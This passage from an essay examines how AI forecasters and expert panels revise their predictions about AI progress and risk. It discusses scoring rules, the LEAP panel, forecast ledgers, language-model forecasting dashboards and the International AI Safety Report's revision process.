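Changing the forecast to 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, the lowest possible. If a tournament scores forecasts every day until the question resolves, a forecaster who delays the change loses 0.25 on average for each day of delay. Silence therefore hurts the forecaster from the first day, although it often benefits experts in the reputational models.

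Scores can also help forecasters see why they were wrong. When Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. The panel's median expert forecast 75% by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd worked out that he had assumed progress would slow partway back to its pace before 2024. He had also misjudged how test scores grow, since a rise from 10% to 20% can take no more progress than a rise from 2% to 4%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

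The choice of which forecasts to score can change the result completely. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions about AI". By early September it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only one had come true. The forecasters behind the other four had all expected too much of AI too soon. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked at a wider range of forecasters and found that most had expected too little. A ledger of loud predictions may discourage exaggeration, but it is weak evidence about experts in general. And if it grades only the original claim, a forecaster gains nothing by revising before the deadline.

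Scoring has no direct effect on forecasts that never resolve, including most of those about extinction. Sarma and colleagues also note that even AGI forecasters have too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated they are. One substitute is to reward people for predicting what others will conclude. LEAP does something similar by asking when most of its members will agree that AGI exists. The Institute can check the answer, but this approach may encourage herding. An expert with a good private reason to disagree with colleagues would score better by predicting the colleagues' opinion than by reporting their own.

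AI systems can revise forecasts without risking a career. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several language models estimate the chances of various catastrophes and update their estimates almost in real time. The Institute says the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, but as with people, accuracy on questions that resolve may not carry over to questions about extinction. The dashboard can't show what experts believe, but it might help an expert explain a revision by pointing to the development that changed the models' estimates.

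### Revision by committee

The *International AI Safety Report* makes revision part of a committee's job. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 experts contribute to it, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advises them. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026.

Contributors who have changed their minds can argue for different wording in the next edition without being publicly named as having done so. Readers expect a new edition to differ from the old one, so the chair and committee don't have to explain why they are revising it at all.

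But a fixed schedule can be too slow. The committee finished writing its first full report in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much better results from a new model. Bengio added a chair's note about them, because reopening the whole text would have taken too long. In October and November 2025 the committee published two shorter "key updates" between the annual reports, because the field was moving too quickly to wait. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

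Committee reports can also hide changes of opinion among the people who write them. For example, the statement that some experts consider human extinction plausible would remain true if the number of contributors who thought so rose from 30 in 100 to 45, or fell to 15. Contributors also have to agree on a text, which favours wording that people on both sides can accept. The updates show that the committee revises its assessment of the evidence, but not whether individual contributors find it easier to revise theirs.

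### Anonymity and accountability

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to revise their views, but it also lets them answer carelessly or dishonestly. An AI company employee could put the risk at 0% to make the industry look safe, and a campaigner could put it at 90% to frighten politicians. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that people may use surveys to express preferences instead of beliefs. LEAP limits this by recording who said what and paying for accuracy, so its members are accountable to the organisers even if the public can't identify them. But the payments offer little protection on the questions about catastrophe by 2100, where an expert with an agenda would most want to cheat.

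Named forecasts let outsiders check a person's record and ask for reasons, but they also bring back the pressure to look consistent. In Li's model, an expert who has reported once has a position to defend. An employee may also need legal advice before publishing an estimate under their own name.

Letting experts choose later whether to reveal their forecasts doesn't solve this. Todd published his, and they were better than most. Suppose that on a panel of 100, half of the 50 most accurate members publish theirs, but only a tenth of the other 50 do. The public would see 30 records, 25 of them (83%) from the more accurate half, and would think the panel more accurate than it was. Organisers could avoid this by asking members to decide before any questions resolve, or by releasing everyone's answers after ten years, when fewer people would have jobs at stake.

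The existing trials don't show how much any of these methods encourages revision. LEAP found that people changed their answers, but it had no comparison group of similar experts who were never asked and did not measure what happened to members' reputations. The Institute could at least test for strategic silence by having a random half of its new members answer under their names.

A committee could also use the panel's method. The *International AI Safety Report* could ask its contributors the same few questions anonymously before each edition, then give numbers instead of writing "some experts". It might report, for example, that 45 of 100 contributors were now seriously worried, up from 30, and that 20 had become more worried while five had become less so. The 25 whose views had changed would not have to announce it.
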